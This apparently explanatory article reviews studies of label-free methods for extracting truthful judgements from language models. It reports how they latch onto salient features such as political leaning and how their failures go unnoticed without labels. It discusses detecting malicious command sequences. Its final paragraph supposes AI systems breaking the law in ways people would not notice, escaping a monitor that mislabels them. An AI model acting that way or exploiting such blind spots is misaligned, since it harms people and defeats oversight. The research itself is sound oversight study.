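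The second test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. Every method was mostly correct when prompted for political leaning, but when prompted for factual correctness, nearly every method's predictions still matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The only exceptions were ensembles built from principal components, the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

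Bootstrapped prompting did better in a third test, on comments from news sites. The model was prompted to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but with every other method, its labels matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. So bootstrapped prompting doesn't always follow the most salient feature.

### Imbalanced data and questions with no factual answer

Imbalance did less harm than expected in one setting. Two kinds of probe did at least as well as with balanced data when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right.

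Malicious computer commands were harder to detect. No method trained on the mostly safe command sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, but a probe trained on a separate, easy task with known labels reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Even these figures may be too high, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could have told the two groups apart by detecting those steps instead of malice.

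In the test that mixed maths solutions with political claims, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

share from maths = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

All the label-free methods stayed below 60%, but a low share can have two causes. A method may give political claims scores as extreme as those for maths, or it may increase the total variation by mainly separating maths from politics, as contrast-consistent search did.

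Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that the method ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. A likely reason is that "liberal claims are True and conservative claims are False" is an easy rule to infer from a few demonstrations. Once most of the labels fit that rule, each new round produces more that do. The final labels predict one another very well, although none of the claims has a factual answer.

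### What this implies for the confidence filter

The study tested bootstrapping without a confidence filter, so any conclusion about a filter is an inference. A filter might have helped if the model had been less confident when it followed the wrong feature, but its scores on the political claims suggest it was not.

A filter can also make a model more likely to adopt a misleading rule, even while it raises accuracy. In a hypothetical version of the professor test, the professor endorses the right solution in 500 problems and the wrong one in another 500. The model is most confident when the professor endorses the solution it reached itself.

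| Professor | Model's answer | Number of answers | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, agrees with professor | 450 | 315 |
| Right | Wrong, disagrees | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right, disagrees | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong, agrees with professor | 200 | 60 |

Filtering raises accuracy from 75% to 85%, but it also raises the share of answers that agree with the professor from 65% to 85%. The kept demonstrations therefore fit "choose what the professor says" exactly as well as "choose the correct solution". The filter has removed most of the cases that distinguish the two rules. A team that measured only the accuracy of its demonstrations would see a clear improvement.

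### Ensembles

An ensemble combines many predictors in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes without using labels, adding them one at a time and reversing the sign of any that disagreed with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples.

Ensembles of principal components kept political leaning from skewing the results on the PolitiFact statements, but did not keep toxicity from skewing them on the news comments. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. If most of the probes respond to the same salient feature, combining them by consensus strengthens that feature's influence.

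### Easy questions with known labels

People can often label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. The probe scored 0.87 on malicious commands, but with the 8-billion-parameter model the same approach reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 achievable without labels on balanced data. It also failed to separate factual correctness from political leaning. Using the easy labels to weight the members of an ensemble, or training on both kinds of data at once, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

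Easy labels don't show how to label a claim that most people get wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that 67 is larger than 51, so a correct label on that claim fits both "label what is true" and "label what people believe". In the earlier calculation with two competing rules, adding any number of such examples left the odds between them unchanged.

Known misconceptions would be more informative. A correctly labelled claim about the Great Wall fits the rule about truth but not the rule about popular opinion, and four such examples would offset four misconceptions that the model had wrongly labelled True. But they also fit a third rule, "label what well-informed people believe". That rule is better than following popular opinion, but it still fails on mistakes that experts share.

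Mahbub and colleagues had people label some of the questions on which ICM was least certain, using four labels for each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy in a survey of global opinion. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random, but accuracy for the other two countries didn't change significantly. Choosing the worst countries probably exaggerates the gain, because some of their low scores may have been bad luck. The method is also poorly suited to shared mistakes, because it has people check uncertain answers and shared mistakes are among the confident ones. Checking a random sample of confident answers would cover shared mistakes, provided the reviewers don't hold the same belief.

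### Failures that nobody notices

A team using a label-free method can track measures such as average confidence, agreement between samples and mutual predictability, but all of them can improve while accuracy falls. In the bootstrapping run that marked every liberal answer correct, the labels would have looked orderly and confidently assigned to anyone who couldn't check them.

Stopping early doesn't solve this, because choosing when to stop requires labels. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resampled a small Llama model's answers to 100 maths problems, with its other answers in the prompt. Over 100 runs, accuracy averaged 45.9% in each run's best round but only 35.6% in the last. That gap is partly luck, since the higher figure comes from the best of 40 rounds. Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy begins to decline, but measuring accuracy requires labels. Shrivastava's team declined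 to report ICM's peak accuracy because finding the peak also requires them.

Even the tests of label-free probes relied partly on labels. A probe trained without labels separates claims into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true, so Canavan and colleagues picked the direction that gave the better AUROC. They also used each layer's performance on ordinary maths problems to choose which layer of the model to read. In real use, a team would have to make both choices some other way.

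Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with these problems built in. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to be safe elsewhere, but one that passes could still fail on a problem nobody thought to include. One of their examples is using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method labelled those actions as legal, no complaint or failed test would reveal the mistake, and people might discover it only after it had caused harm.
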